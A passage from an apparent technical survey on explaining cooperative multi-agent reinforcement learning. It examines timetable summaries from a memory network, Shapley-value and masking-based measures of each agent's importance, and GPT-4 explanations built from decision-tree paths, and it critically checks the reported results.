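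Suppose the network has stored the event "all four tanks move west at time 0.25". It represents a time t by the pair (t, 1 − t), so the stored pair is (0.25, 0.75). In another game the tanks do the same at time 0.20, which gives the pair (0.20, 0.80). The smaller number in each position is 0.20 and 0.75, so m = (0.20 + 0.75) / 1 = 0.95. The actions match perfectly. With a vigilance of 0.9, the new event joins the stored category. At the fastest learning rate, the stored pair becomes (0.20, 0.75), which covers all times from 0.20 to 0.25. With a vigilance of 1, the network creates a second category instead.

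Lower vigilance therefore produces fewer, broader categories. When Wang and colleagues stored 100 battles from the shooting game, lowering the vigilance for events from 1.0 to 0.95 reduced the event categories from 6,705 to 2,692. The network's accuracy at recalling a whole battle from its opening part also fell, from 100% to as low as 88%. MEASE keeps the vigilance for events at 1.0, so two events share a category only if every agent did the same thing at the same time step.

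The network stores the order of events through decay. Each new event gets an activation of 1, and the network multiplies all earlier activations by 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, the sequence "advance, attack enemy 1, attack enemy 4" leaves activations of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. To replay the sequence, the network subtracts each activation from 1, which gives 0.19, 0.1 and 0, and reads out the events from the largest number to the smallest.

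This pattern of activations represents the whole game. MEASE compares it with stored games by the cosine of the angle between them:

m = x · w / (‖x‖ ‖w‖) ≥ ρ

The vigilance here is only 0.25. If the decay is slight, all events count about equally, and two won games of the same length can share a category when the joint actions are identical at about a quarter of the time steps. One category can therefore combine games that differed at most steps. Wai and colleagues report these numbers of categories:

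| Scenario | Agents | Joint actions in the log | Event categories | Episode categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Passage | 2 | 100,000 | 3,405 | 149 |
| Balance | 3 | 99,964 | 3,883 | 59 |
| 4t1sp (four tanks, one target) | 4 | 37,647 | 8,012 | 48 |
| 4t8sp (four tanks, eight strategic points) | 4 | 44,500 | 17,608 | 58 |

The paper describes the log as 1,000 games per scenario, but the 44,500 joint actions for 4t8sp would fill only about 175 games of the length shown in that scenario's published timetable.

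### From the memory to a timetable

To produce a summary, the program divides the longest possible game into equal intervals. The user chooses their number, the abstraction factor. For each interval, the program averages the stored events:

x = Σⱼ Tⱼ wⱼ / Σⱼ Tⱼ

The weight Tⱼ measures how well the time of event j fits the interval. The formula does not include how often an event occurred, so a joint action from a single game gets as much weight as one from hundreds of games.

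In the second stage, the program keeps only the actions that at least M agents perform in each interval. It then merges consecutive identical entries and records the number of repetitions.

The 2023 study by Wai and colleagues gives the actions of all four tanks before this stage, in ten intervals of three steps. The last three columns apply the filter with different values of M (the enemies have the numbers 0 to 3):

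| Steps | Actions of tanks 1 to 4 | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | all west | west | west | west |
| 4–6 | south, north, north, south | south, north | – | – |
| 7–9 | all west | west | west | west |
| 10–12 | all east | east | east | east |
| 13–15 | all attack 0 | attack 0 | attack 0 | attack 0 |
| 16–18 | all attack 3 | attack 3 | attack 3 | attack 3 |
| 19–21 | attack 1, 3, 1, 1 | attack 1 | attack 1 | – |
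| 22–24 | attack 1, 1, 2, 1 | attack 1 | attack 1 | – |
| 25–27 | all attack 2 | attack 2 | attack 2 | attack 2 |
| 28–30 | attack 2, 2, 2, move east | attack 2 | attack 2 | – |

With M = 2, merging leaves eight entries, one of which is "at least two tanks attack enemy 1, twice in a row, steps 19 to 24". The timetable shows the tanks backing off, spreading out, advancing and then destroying the enemies in a fixed order. The program outputs only the actions, so a person has to recognise "south, north" as spreading out.

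With M = 3, the spreading disappears, because only two tanks go each way. The two westward entries are now adjacent on the list, so the program merges them into "west, twice, steps 1 to 9". A reader would conclude that the team simply drove west for nine steps. With M = 4, the attack on enemy 1 disappears too, although three of the four tanks were attacking it at any given time.

The filter works poorly for teams with specialists. With M = 2, a summary of the medic and the engineer's missions would contain only the steps on which both moved in the same direction, omitting all clearing and treatment. Wai and colleagues assume that all agents are alike and choose from the same list of discrete actions. But even identical agents can take on different roles. In Balance, three robots carry a package on a beam, and the published timetable has intervals with three different actions. A threshold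 of two agents out of three can leave at most one action per interval, so this timetable apparently comes from a lower threshold than the reported M = 2.

A timetable also drops the agents' identities. "South, north" does not specify which tanks go south, and in some formations that could matter.

### Running the timetable as the team's strategy

Balance and Joint Passage run in VMAS, a simulator of simple two-dimensional physics that Bettini, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2022) built for research on teams of robots. The tank scenarios come from MOSMAC, a set of StarCraft tasks that Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2025) created, in which a team has to reach a target as well as fight. In all four scenarios, the original policies were neural networks trained together with QMIX, a standard method.

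In the main test of MEASE, the tanks ignored their networks and followed the timetable. There were ten runs of 1,000 games each. Wai and colleagues also tried three altered timetables:

| Strategy | Games won | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 93.7% ± 3.4 | 19.53 |
| Timetable | 93.2% ± 1.1 | 19.59 |
| At step 4, "west, north" instead of "south, north" | 88.1% ± 1.2 | 19.26 |
| At step 8, "north, west" instead of "west" | 69.9% ± 2.0 | 18.03 |
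| No spreading out | 19.8% ± 3.9 | 14.30 |

The timetable won 99.5% as many games as the networks, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper's abstract puts the result at 93% of the original policy's performance, which seems to confuse this ratio with the timetable's own win rate. The paper does not name the scenario next to the results, but the altered steps match the timetable for 4t1sp, in which four tanks head for a single target on a small map. That timetable is almost the same as the one from 2023, with the enemies renumbered. (In a separate user study, 31 people rated explanations of the tank games for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction.)

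The team loses four games out of five when the timetable is altered to omit the entry for spreading out, even though that entry covers only three of the thirty steps. Setting M to 3 would have removed the same entry from the summary.

However, the drops may overstate how much each move matters to the trained team. The networks receive new observations at every step and might recover from a bad move, whereas a timetable continues with the next entry regardless of what has happened.

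### Why a fixed schedule can win

Wai and colleagues conclude that the timetable faithfully represents the coordination the networks learned. The win rate is weaker evidence than this conclusion needs, because some StarCraft scenarios hardly require a team to react to anything. If a game always starts in the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, some fixed sequence of actions is as good as the best possible policy. Ellis and colleagues tested how close the original StarCraft benchmark comes to this by training agents that received only the time step and their own identity. In several scenarios, these agents won as often as agents with full observations. They failed to learn a good policy with either of two training methods in only four of the fourteen scenarios.

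The tank scenario seems to be of the same kind, and Wai and colleagues rate its randomness as low. Geng and colleagues designed MOSMAC's standard game with four tanks to rule out fixed schedules, by placing the target at random within a central area in every game. But the published timetable ends with the last attack and contains no moves that depend on the target's position. If that position had changed from game to game, tanks following the timetable could hardly have won 93% of games unless they happened to fight close enough to the target, so it seems more likely that the target was fixed.

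The trained team also varied its play more than the timetable suggests. The 8,012 event categories for 4t1sp are spread over at most 50 time steps, an average of at least 160 different joint actions per step. Some of this variation may be irrelevant to winning, and a summary should leave that out. But some may be the networks' response to small differences between games, which a timetable without conditions cannot explain.

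A useful comparison would have been to replay the recorded actions of a single won game. If this also won about 93% of the games, we could infer little about the memory network from its high win rate. The timetable would still have the advantage of being much shorter than the recording.

Balance would be a harder test, because the package starts at a random place on the beam and the robots have to correct the tilt in a different direction depending on which side it lies. No single timetable can do both. Wai and colleagues report no test of a timetable as a strategy in either VMAS scenario. The memory holds 59 categories of game for Balance, some of which may correspond to different starting positions, but the robots could not choose among them without a record of the state. In 2023, Wai and colleagues proposed adding information about the state, and they still list it as future work in 2026.

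## Models that estimate which agent influenced the outcome

A timetable of joint actions leaves out which tank did what, so a reader can't tell whether one of the four contributed nothing. The shared reward doesn't help. If the medic and the engineer earn 10 points on a mission, the log shows the same 10 points for both, even if one of them spent the whole mission walking into a wall. To find out whose behaviour mattered, an interpreter has to estimate how the mission would have gone if one agent had behaved differently. Its output is a score for each agent. (The reasons behind an agent's actions are a matter for other methods, such as explanations in words.)

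### Dividing ten points between two agents

Suppose that someone runs many missions with each possible team and averages the points:

| Team | Average points |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Medic alone | 2 |
| Engineer alone | 0 |
| Both | 10 |

The medic alone can reach only the few victims who are not under rubble. Measuring each agent's importance by how many points the full team loses without it double-counts the 8 points that required both agents. The team loses 10 points without the medic and 8 without the engineer, which adds up to 18 points for a mission that earned 10.

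The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, avoids the double counting. Agents join the team one at a time, each gets credit for the points it adds on joining, and the credit is averaged over all possible orders:

| Order | Medic adds | Engineer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Medic joins first | 2 | 8 |
| Engineer joins first | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

For a team N of n agents, the general formula is

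φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all groups S that do not contain agent i

where v(S) is the average reward when only the agents in S take part. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in S join before i. If a team of nobody earns nothing, the values add up to the full team's reward. Agents that add the same amount to every group get the same credit, and an agent that never adds anything gets none. The even split of the 8 joint points comes from these fairness rules, and not from anything observed in the missions.

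### The cost of trying every team

Two agents form four possible groups, counting the empty one, and n agents form 2ⁿ. A StarCraft team of 27 units has more than 134 million possible groups, and each needs many runs because the results vary.

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, sample the groups instead. For each agent, they draw M random groups and run one episode with the agent and one without it, which takes 2Mn episodes for n agents. With three trained predators chasing a prey and M = 1,000, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. When they gave the predators different speeds, faster predators got higher values. Sampling is still slow. With five agents harvesting apples, 1,000 samples per agent took about ten hours.

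Shapley values can help a developer find agents that contribute little. In a harvesting team of six, one agent had a value close to zero, and recordings showed it wandering without picking apples. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. But Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that a Shapley value cannot explain a single episode or action, because it is an average over many episodes.

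A cheaper measure comes from Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*. At each step, their program copies the simulator once per agent and makes that agent do nothing in its copy. The agent's importance is the average difference in reward:

Iᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ (rₜ − rₜ,₋ᵢ)

Here rₜ is the team's reward at step t, and rₜ,₋ᵢ is the reward if agent i does nothing at that step. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and the scores correlated strongly with Shapley values in foraging and warehouse tasks. However, the formula counts only the reward at the same step. In the rescue mission, the engineer would get no credit for clearing, because it brings no reward until the medic treats the victim some steps later.

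### EMAI: a second team that disturbs the first

A trained network can take delayed effects into account and give a score at every step without new runs. EMAI, the method that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, leaves the original team unchanged and trains a second team of "masking agents", one for each original agent. Each training step works like this:

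1. Every original agent chooses an action from its observation, as usual.
2. Its masking agent receives the same observation and chooses 0 or 1.
3. After a 0, the original action goes ahead. After a 1, the program replaces it with a random action.
4. The masking agents receive the team's ordinary reward plus a bonus β for each action they replaced.

The bonus encourages the masking agents to disturb as many original agents as possible, while the ordinary reward discourages them from disturbing any whose actions the team needs. The training loss also penalises the gap between the disturbed team's expected reward and the original team's, which the researchers estimate from 500 runs. After training, a low probability of masking an agent at a given moment means that the agent is important at that moment.

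Training the masking agents is a multi-agent problem because their choices depend on one another. Random moves by the medic may do little harm while the engineer is still clearing rubble, but a lot of harm once a victim is within reach. Disturbing both agents at once may do more harm than disturbing each separately would in total. Chen and colleagues therefore train the masking agents together, using a central network that combines their value estimates. After training, each masking agent acts on its own observation. Because the masking agents share a reward, their training has to solve the same credit problem that EMAI is meant to explain.

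EMAI's scores do not add up to the team's total reward, and they depend on β. Interchangeable agents can also get very different scores. In the earlier example of two defenders beside an exposed target, the value is 10 if both stay, 9 if one strays and 0 if both do. If a masked defender strays, and the bonus is worth more than 1 point but less than 9, the masking agents do best by masking only one defender. That defender then looks unimportant and the other essential, whereas the Shapley value would give each of them 5.

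EMAI needs only black-box access to the agents, but the builder must have the simulator and be able to override the agents' actions in it.

### How EMAI did in tests

Chen and colleagues compared their method with three others on seven tasks. One of these, StateMask, finds important time steps for a single agent, so they ran it separately for each agent. The other two use information from inside the system. One uses value estimates from training, and the other uses gradients of the action probabilities.

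In the main test, the program randomises the action of the highest-scoring agent at every step. It compares the effect with that of randomising an agent picked by chance:

RRD = |Rₑ − Rₒ| / |Rᵣ − Rₒ|

Rₒ is the original team's reward, Rₑ is the reward after disturbing the agents the explanation picked, and Rᵣ is the reward after disturbing random agents. EMAI had the highest ratio in all seven tasks, by 11% to 118%. In a battle of 27 units against 30, the other methods picked agents about as well as chance or worse.

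The researchers call this ratio fidelity, although it has nothing to do with predicting an agent's actions. The test also favours EMAI, because random actions are exactly the disturbance it trained on. Two further tests are better evidence. In one, the researchers "attacked" the highest-scoring agent by adding noise to its observations. In the other, they "patched" its action with one from a similar situation in a high-reward episode. These are the average changes in reward:

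| Task | Attack, best other method | Attack, EMAI | Patch, best other method | Patch, EMAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, mixed units | −0.25 | −0.68 | +0.37 | +0.75 |
| StarCraft, 8 units | −0.53 | −1.43 | +0.71 | +0.92 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | −0.48 | −1.41 | +0.90 | +1.11 |
| Football, counter-attack | −3.45 | −4.45 | +0.07 | +1.44 |
| Football, three against one and a keeper | −1.89 | −2.30 | +0.03 | +0.33 |
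| Particle world, spreading out | −18.14 | −23.57 | +10.56 | +12.57 |
| Particle world, with communication | −6.24 | −7.18 | +0.24 | +0.72 |

EMAI came first every time, but its patching gains in the second football task and the last particle world were smaller than their standard deviations. Its scores can also reveal behaviour that is easy to miss. In the battle against 30 units, the important agents were often on the flanks, where they spread out to half-encircle the enemy.

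*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) adds a way for agents to share which states they have already disturbed. In the second football task, disturbing the critical steps reduced the reward by 3.25, compared with 2.00 for EMAI. But MAGIC-MASK trains the agents and the masks together, so the two figures may come from different football teams. The larger drop could mean that the explanation is better or that the team is easier to disrupt.

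### Reading influence from a graph network

An older approach leaves the agents undisturbed. In *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a graph network on 500,000 recorded games to predict every agent's next action.

The network represents each agent and object as a node that holds its position, type and, for agents, last action. Edges lead from every object to every agent and between the agents. For each edge, the network computes a message, a vector of numbers, from the nodes at both ends. It adds up the messages that reach an agent and combines the sum with a memory of earlier steps to predict the agent's action. The researchers use the magnitude of a message vector as a measure of how strongly the sender influences the receiver.

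In the game Stag Hunt, an agent can collect apples alone for 5 points, or two agents can capture a stag together for 10. The strongest edges predicted which object an agent would move towards. An edge from a stag grew stronger when the stag became available. The edge between the two agents was stronger just before they captured a stag than just after, but collecting an apple, which takes no teamwork, had no such effect. The edge between the agents was also stronger when apples were scarce.

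These patterns make sense, but a strong edge may reflect a correlation rather than an effect. Suppose the medic and the engineer both go east whenever an alarm sounds there, and neither reacts to the other. If the medic hears the alarm one step earlier, the medic's last move predicts the engineer's next one. A network trained to predict actions is likely to use that signal, especially if the alarm is missing from the graph, and the edge from the medic becomes strong. Yet forcing the medic to go west would not change the engineer's move. A long message may also have little effect on the prediction, because later layers can discard parts of it and other messages can cancel it out.

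Tacchetti and colleagues also trained a network to predict each agent's future reward, with and without the edge between the agents. Around the capture of a stag, the network predicted a higher reward with the edge, which they interpret as the teammate helping. But deleting the edge only withholds information about the teammate from the network and doesn't remove the teammate from the game, so the difference measures how informative the teammate's position is.

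*MAGIC* (2026, unrelated to *MAGIC-MASK*) replaces one agent's action while keeping the state and the teammates' simultaneous actions the same. A learned model of the environment then predicts how the teammates' later states would differ. This handles the alarm example if the model predicts well for actions the agent rarely takes. However, *MAGIC* uses the results to train agents, not to explain agents that are already trained. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides the effect of a single action among the agents whose reactions passed it on, again using Shapley values.

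### MACIE: a causal model with Shapley values

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines these ideas in one program. It fits a causal graph and a set of prediction models to recorded play. Then it replaces one agent's actions with random ones for a whole episode, uses the fitted models to predict how everything else would respond, and repeats this five times per agent. The agent's score is the actual outcome minus the average predicted outcome. The program then uses Shapley values over sampled groups of agents to correct the scores for interactions, and turns the scores into text with sentence templates.

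The tests covered 90 episodes in four small environments. The agents followed simple greedy rules rather than learned behaviour, and Weinberg set their skill level by hand.

| Environment | Team outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Synergy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 7.69 | 4.87 | 5.33 | | −0.10 |
| Cooperative navigation | −73.44 | −6.60 | −9.41 | −10.46 | 0.46 |
| Predator-prey | 0.00 | −8.33 | 3.33 | | −1.00 |
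| Traffic lights | −4.53 | −1.08 | −0.54 | −0.71 | 0.34 |

In grid navigation, the more skilled agent got slightly more credit, as it should. The other results are harder to trust. Seven of the ten agents have negative scores, which would mean that random actions would have been better. But for cooperative navigation, Weinberg also reports that the agents improved the outcome by 6.60 to 10.46 points, which are their negative scores with the sign reversed.

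The synergy index is supposed to show whether the team achieves more than its members do separately:

SI = (Y(team) − Σᵢ Y(i alone)) / max(Y(team), Σᵢ Y(i alone))

Weinberg takes the value of 0.46 to mean that the team did 46% better than the sum of its members. But when both totals are negative, the formula's denominator is negative too, so a positive index means the team did worse than the sum. Here, a team outcome of −73.44 and an index of 0.46 imply a sum of about −50.

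MACIE took an average of 0.79 seconds per environment. But two or three agents form only four or eight groups, and the program sampled 12 to 15, so these tests show little about larger teams. The causal graph doesn't solve the alarm problem either, because standard algorithms for learning such graphs from records assume that the records include every common cause.

### Absent, idle or acting at random

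All these scores depend on what replaces the behaviour of the agent in question:

| Method | What happens to the agent | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value in game theory | it is absent | whole game |
| Heuillet and colleagues | it does nothing, acts at random or takes a teammate's actions | whole episode |
| Mahjoub and colleagues | it does nothing | one step |
| EMAI | it acts at random | steps that the masking agents choose |
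| Tacchetti and colleagues | it plays on, but the network loses its edge to the teammate | |
| MACIE | it acts at random | whole episode |

The way an agent is "removed" can reverse the ranking. With absent agents, the medic's credit was 6 and the engineer's was 4. The scores change if the "removed" agent instead stays in the building and acts at random. An engineer acting at random clears a little rubble by accident, which raises the medic's score from 2 points to 3. A medic acting at random still finds some victims in the rooms that a competent engineer has cleared, which earns 4 points instead of 0. If both act at random, they earn 1.

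| | Agents absent | Agents acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Neither works normally | 0 | 1 |
| Only the medic works normally | 2 | 3 |
| Only the engineer works normally | 0 | 4 |
| Both work normally | 10 | 10 |
| Medic's credit | 6 | 4 |
| Engineer's credit | 4 | 5 |

The random version divides only 9 points, since two agents acting at random already earn 1. The engineer now ranks first, although the trained team hasn't changed.

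In the apple-harvesting game, Heuillet and colleagues found an average gap of 73.1 reward units between scores based on idle agents and scores based on random ones. Randomly moving agents ruined trees by stripping them of apples. Heuillet and colleagues recommend idle agents where the game allows it, because they interfere least. But the best choice depends on the question. An operator deciding whether to send the engineer needs a comparison with an absent engineer. Erratic behaviour may be a better comparison for assessing the risk that the engineer's controls fail. Weinberg uses random actions to represent an agent that has learned nothing.

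Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found a similar dependence in teams of language models. In teams with a coordinator, removing agents concentrated the credit on a few of them, while replacing an agent's underlying model spread it almost evenly. In a planning task, removal scored 0.58 and replacement 0.93 on a scale where 1 means perfectly even credit. They also found that removing one agent at a time identified the key agents as well as methods that try many groups, with between a twelfth and a half of the computation. Removing one agent at a time is therefore enough to find a weak point in a team, but not to divide the credit among its members.

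Removing an agent also puts its teammates in situations they may never have seen in training. A medic that has always worked with an engineer might wait outside a blocked room for the rest of the mission, whereas a medic trained alone would look for other victims. The engineer's score then includes points that the team lost only because the medic had never learned to work alone.

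## Prompting a language model with a decision path

An influence score can show that a rescue team needs its engineer, but not why the engineer went east. To explain such choices in plain English, Zhang and colleagues combine a decision tree with a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots. The tree supplies the facts the action depended on, and the language model writes an explanation from them. They prompt an ordinary language model instead of fine-tuning one (training it further for the task), as is done for some other interpreters.

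### From the tree to a sentence

The method has three steps:

1. Distil the agent's policy into a decision tree with DAgger. This is necessary only once per agent.
2. Extract the decision path for the state in question.
3. Turn each condition on the path into a short sentence with a template, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", and put the list into a prompt for the language model.

The prompt has four parts:

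- **The environment:** the rules of the building and what each agent can do.
- **The meaning of the path:** the conditions are the facts the agent used, and the agent may not be acting optimally.
- **Three examples:** each has a path, an action and an explanation by a human expert.
- **The case to explain:** the new path and the agent's action.

Only the last part of the prompt changes between questions, and a program fills it in. The description of the environment also corrects some of the language models' errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to confuse north and south in this coordinate system, and they treated rubble as an obstacle to movement, which it isn't in this building.

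The method uses DAgger, so it needs an agent it can query, not just recordings. Zhang, Guo and colleagues fitted the tree to ordinary runs in an earlier version, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023). This avoids the queries but allows the tree to drift from the agent's behavior.

If the tree's action differs from the agent's, the system gives no explanation. For an engineer that explores first, the tree matched 83% of actions over 5,000 test runs, so about one step in six would go unexplained, and those may be the steps that puzzle an observer most.

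The language model also has to decide which conditions matter. In one example in the prompt, the engineer moves east from room (0, 2) to room (1, 2), and the path has 32 conditions, all of which must hold for it to apply. Most are negative, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 3)", but two place rubble in rooms (2, 2) and (3, 4). The expert mentions only the rubble in (2, 2), which makes sense of the move east, and concludes that the engineer is looking for rubble to clear.

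Five of the 32 conditions concern the medic's position, and the explanation omits all of them. They may be artifacts of how the algorithm fitted the tree. But if the engineer's step did depend on the medic, the explanation leaves out part of the reason for it.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, consider such omissions a fault. They had three language models turn summaries of an agent's behaviour into text, and the models dropped some of the information. Their system instead fills in a template to produce the explanation, and uses the language model only to translate the user's question into a database query. A template would keep all 32 conditions, so the explanation would be complete but hard to read.

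### Two reasons for one step east

The engineer in room (1, 0) that moves east may be on its way to clear rubble or to explore. Suppose that there is rubble in (2, 1) and that (3, 0) is unexplored. Each habit produces a different tree, and so a different path for the same step:

| | Clears rubble at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that the path tests | mostly whether rooms contain rubble | mostly whether rooms are explored |
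| Decisive condition | room (2, 1) contains rubble | room (3, 0) is unexplored |
| Explanation | it is approaching the rubble in (2, 1) | it is heading for (3, 0) and leaving the rubble for later |
| Next step | south | east |

The second explanation relies partly on what is missing from the path. The engineer has information about the rubble, but its path contains no test for rubble, so the language model can infer that rubble doesn't affect the engineer's current action.

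This inference is risky, because a tree can leave out a fact that the agent uses. If two facts nearly always occur together in the training data, the tree may test only one of them. In a sample conversation from the first version, a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 replied that the medic might not have observed the victim, or that rescuing this victim was not among its criteria, possibly because of a flaw in its decision-making. A badly fitted tree could have led to the same reply. The later prompt doesn't mention a tree and presents the conditions as directly related to the agent's choice.

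### How often the explanations were right

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of rules for the medic and the engineer. The first set makes the agents clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they find them. The second makes them explore every room first, and the third makes them follow a fixed route and ignore everything else.

GPT-4 then explained the agents' actions from three kinds of prompt. One contained the decision path, another contained samples of the agent's states and actions, and the third had no data on the agent's behaviour beyond the current observation and action. A human expert judged 20 explanations for each combination, ten per agent. A goal counted as short-term if the agent would reach it with the current action, and as long-term if it needed more steps. In ambiguous situations, both purposeful behaviours led to the same action now but to different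 actions at the next step. These are the shares of explanations that identified the agent's strategy:

| Behaviour | Situation | Path | Samples | No behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues at once | long-term goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| | short-term goal | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| | ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explores first | long-term goal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| | short-term goal | 100% | 70% | 40% |
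| | ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Each cell has 20 explanations, so 70% and 75% differ by a single explanation. The difference between 90% and 0%, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

In the ambiguous situations, GPT-4 could not distinguish the two strategies without behaviour data. It defaulted to describing what a sensible rescuer would do, so it was right 70% of the time for agents that rescue at once and never for agents that explore first. Someone who tested the interpreter only on agents that rescue at once could easily mistake this accuracy for insight into the agent.

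The samples did not correct the assumption either. Only five fit into the prompt in the first version of the method, and five steps may contain little evidence of a strategy.

The comparison is not quite fair to the other two prompts, however. In the published prompts for search and rescue, only the one with the path warns that the agent may not be acting optimally. The path is also written in English sentences, whereas the other two prompts describe each room with a row of ones and zeros. Zhang and colleagues used numbers to save space, since one full observation takes about 1,200 tokens, or word fragments, in English and 440 as numbers. Some of the path's advantage may therefore come from the warning or the format. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) suggests that the wording matters, because a request to explain why an agent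 chose an action presumes that the action was correct, though it did not test a neutral wording.

The path was less useful for identifying the agent's exact destination. For agents that explore first, explanations based on the path named the right room in 25% of the long-term cases, 35% of the ambiguous ones and 70% of the short-term ones. In the short-term cases, explanations based on the samples named the right room 95% of the time, and explanations produced without behaviour data did so 90% of the time. An operator would learn that the engineer is exploring, but often not which room it is heading for.

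Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger automated comparison, using the language model GPT-4o to rank the explanations from the three prompts. They gave it the correct explanation, generated from the hand-written rules, and the three candidates in random order. The tests covered 100 samples per setting, four language models and two further environments, the video game Pacman and a grid world called BabyAI.

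Explanations written with the decision path usually ranked first. For agents that explore first, GPT-4o judged these explanations best at identifying the strategy in 52% of cases when GPT-4 wrote them and in 77% when Starling, a much smaller model, wrote them. Random ranking would give 33%. Two changes to the prompt's formatting made little difference. In Pacman, however, GPT-4's explanations ranked first for correctness more often without behaviour data (40%) than with the path (32%).

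### Predicting the next step

If an explanation captures the agent's intention, it should help to predict what the agent does next. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to predict the next action from the explanation it had just written:

| Behaviour | Situation | Path | Samples | No behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues at once | long-term goal | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| | short-term goal | 40% | 75% | 65% |
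| | ambiguous | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Explores first | long-term goal | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| | short-term goal | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| | ambiguous | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Fixed route | | 40% | 65% | 35% |

The fall to 40% occurs because a path contains only the conditions for the current action. When the engineer is about to clear the rubble in its own room, the path may contain little more than the conditions that led to that action. Once the rubble is gone, the next step depends on rubble and victims in other rooms, which the path may not include. GPT-4 still gave a correct reason for the next action in 75% of these cases, so it often predicted the engineer's next goal but not the direction it would move. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the current observation to the prompt.

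The fixed route produced the opposite error. With samples, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the next actions but never identified the reason for them. It noticed that the agent mostly moved north and south, and it could rule out moves that would leave the grid. This is a small example of fidelity without faithfulness. (A study with 29 people tested whether the explanations also help human readers to predict actions.)

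### False statements

A hallucination in an explanation is a false statement about the situation or the agent. For example, an explanation can name the right strategy but place a victim in the wrong room. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports hallucination rates for the same three prompts. Depending on the behaviour and the situation, 0% to 15% of explanations contained hallucinations when the prompt included the path, compared with 12% to 60% when it included no behaviour data.

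Raw samples sometimes led to more false claims than giving the model no behaviour data. For agents on a fixed route, the rate of false claims was 57% with samples, 30% without behaviour data and 5% with the decision path. Zhang and colleagues observed that GPT-4 was more cautious without behaviour data and so made fewer false claims, but its explanations were less accurate. The format of the samples may also have contributed, because a model can misread a long table of ones and zeros more easily than a sentence about rubble.

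Hallucination rates did not correlate with the accuracy of the predicted actions. Checking one is therefore no substitute for checking the other.

### Scripted agents and older models

All these accuracy figures come from agents with hand-written rules. The rules supplied the correct answers, but they also made the task easier than explaining a trained team would be, in at least three ways.

A hand-written agent follows one strategy that can be described in a sentence, whereas a trained network may mix several or follow one that has no name. The hand-written rules also depend on facts that the tree can test, such as whether a room is explored, so the missing-predicate problem hardly arises. The prompt's three examples came from the same three behaviours that the researchers then tested, so GPT-4 had to recognise a behaviour whose explanation was already in the prompt. But a trained team may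 behave in a way that none of the examples cover.

The test also didn't cover coordination. The expert scored the explanations for strategy, type of goal and exact goal, but not for whether they described the teammate's part correctly. The results therefore don't show whether the method can explain, for example, that an engineer went east because the medic had taken the west. Boggess and colleagues do explain trained teams, but without a language model, and they list adding one as future work.

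The language models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, all from 2023 or earlier. The expert's results in the 2025 paper are the same as those in *Understanding Your Agent* from November 2023. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a prompt could include hundreds of samples instead of the five used with GPT-4. That might reduce the decision path's advantage, or the right strategy might still be hard to find in a long log.

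More recent studies cover only parts of this question. In November 2026, Qian and colleagues used the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe decision trees copied from trained networks. But they studied only single agents, and their 50-person study tested how well participants could follow the tree, not whether the generated sentences were correct.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested whether newer models know the facts from which an explanation starts. They used seven single-agent tasks small enough for a program to calculate the exact answers. The questions included which action is best, which of two states is safer, and whether a group of states contains a dead end. On the questions they expected to be hardest, the scores were:

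| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random answers | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

Qwen3.5's average ranged from 99% on the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle to 59% on a scheduling task. An explainer must get such facts right to be reliable, but that isn't enough, because the questions are about optimal behaviour, not what a particular agent does. A model that can accurately predict what a good engineer would do might even be more likely to attribute good reasons to a bad engineer.

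### Letting the language model choose the tool

Users can ask follow-up questions, such as what the engineer would have done if a room had contained rubble. The language model answers from the decision path and its own earlier explanation. It doesn't run the tree or the agent in the changed situation, so the answer may be wrong even if the first explanation was right.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, leave such questions to programs that can calculate an answer. Their system explains one trained agent, which sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at required levels. The language model GPT-4.1 runs in five roles, each with its own instructions:

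- The coordinator chooses an explanation tool and its settings.
- The coder writes any program code that the tool needs.
- The evaluator checks whether the code does what the user asked for.
- The debugger turns error messages into advice for the coder.
- The explainer describes the tool's output in words.

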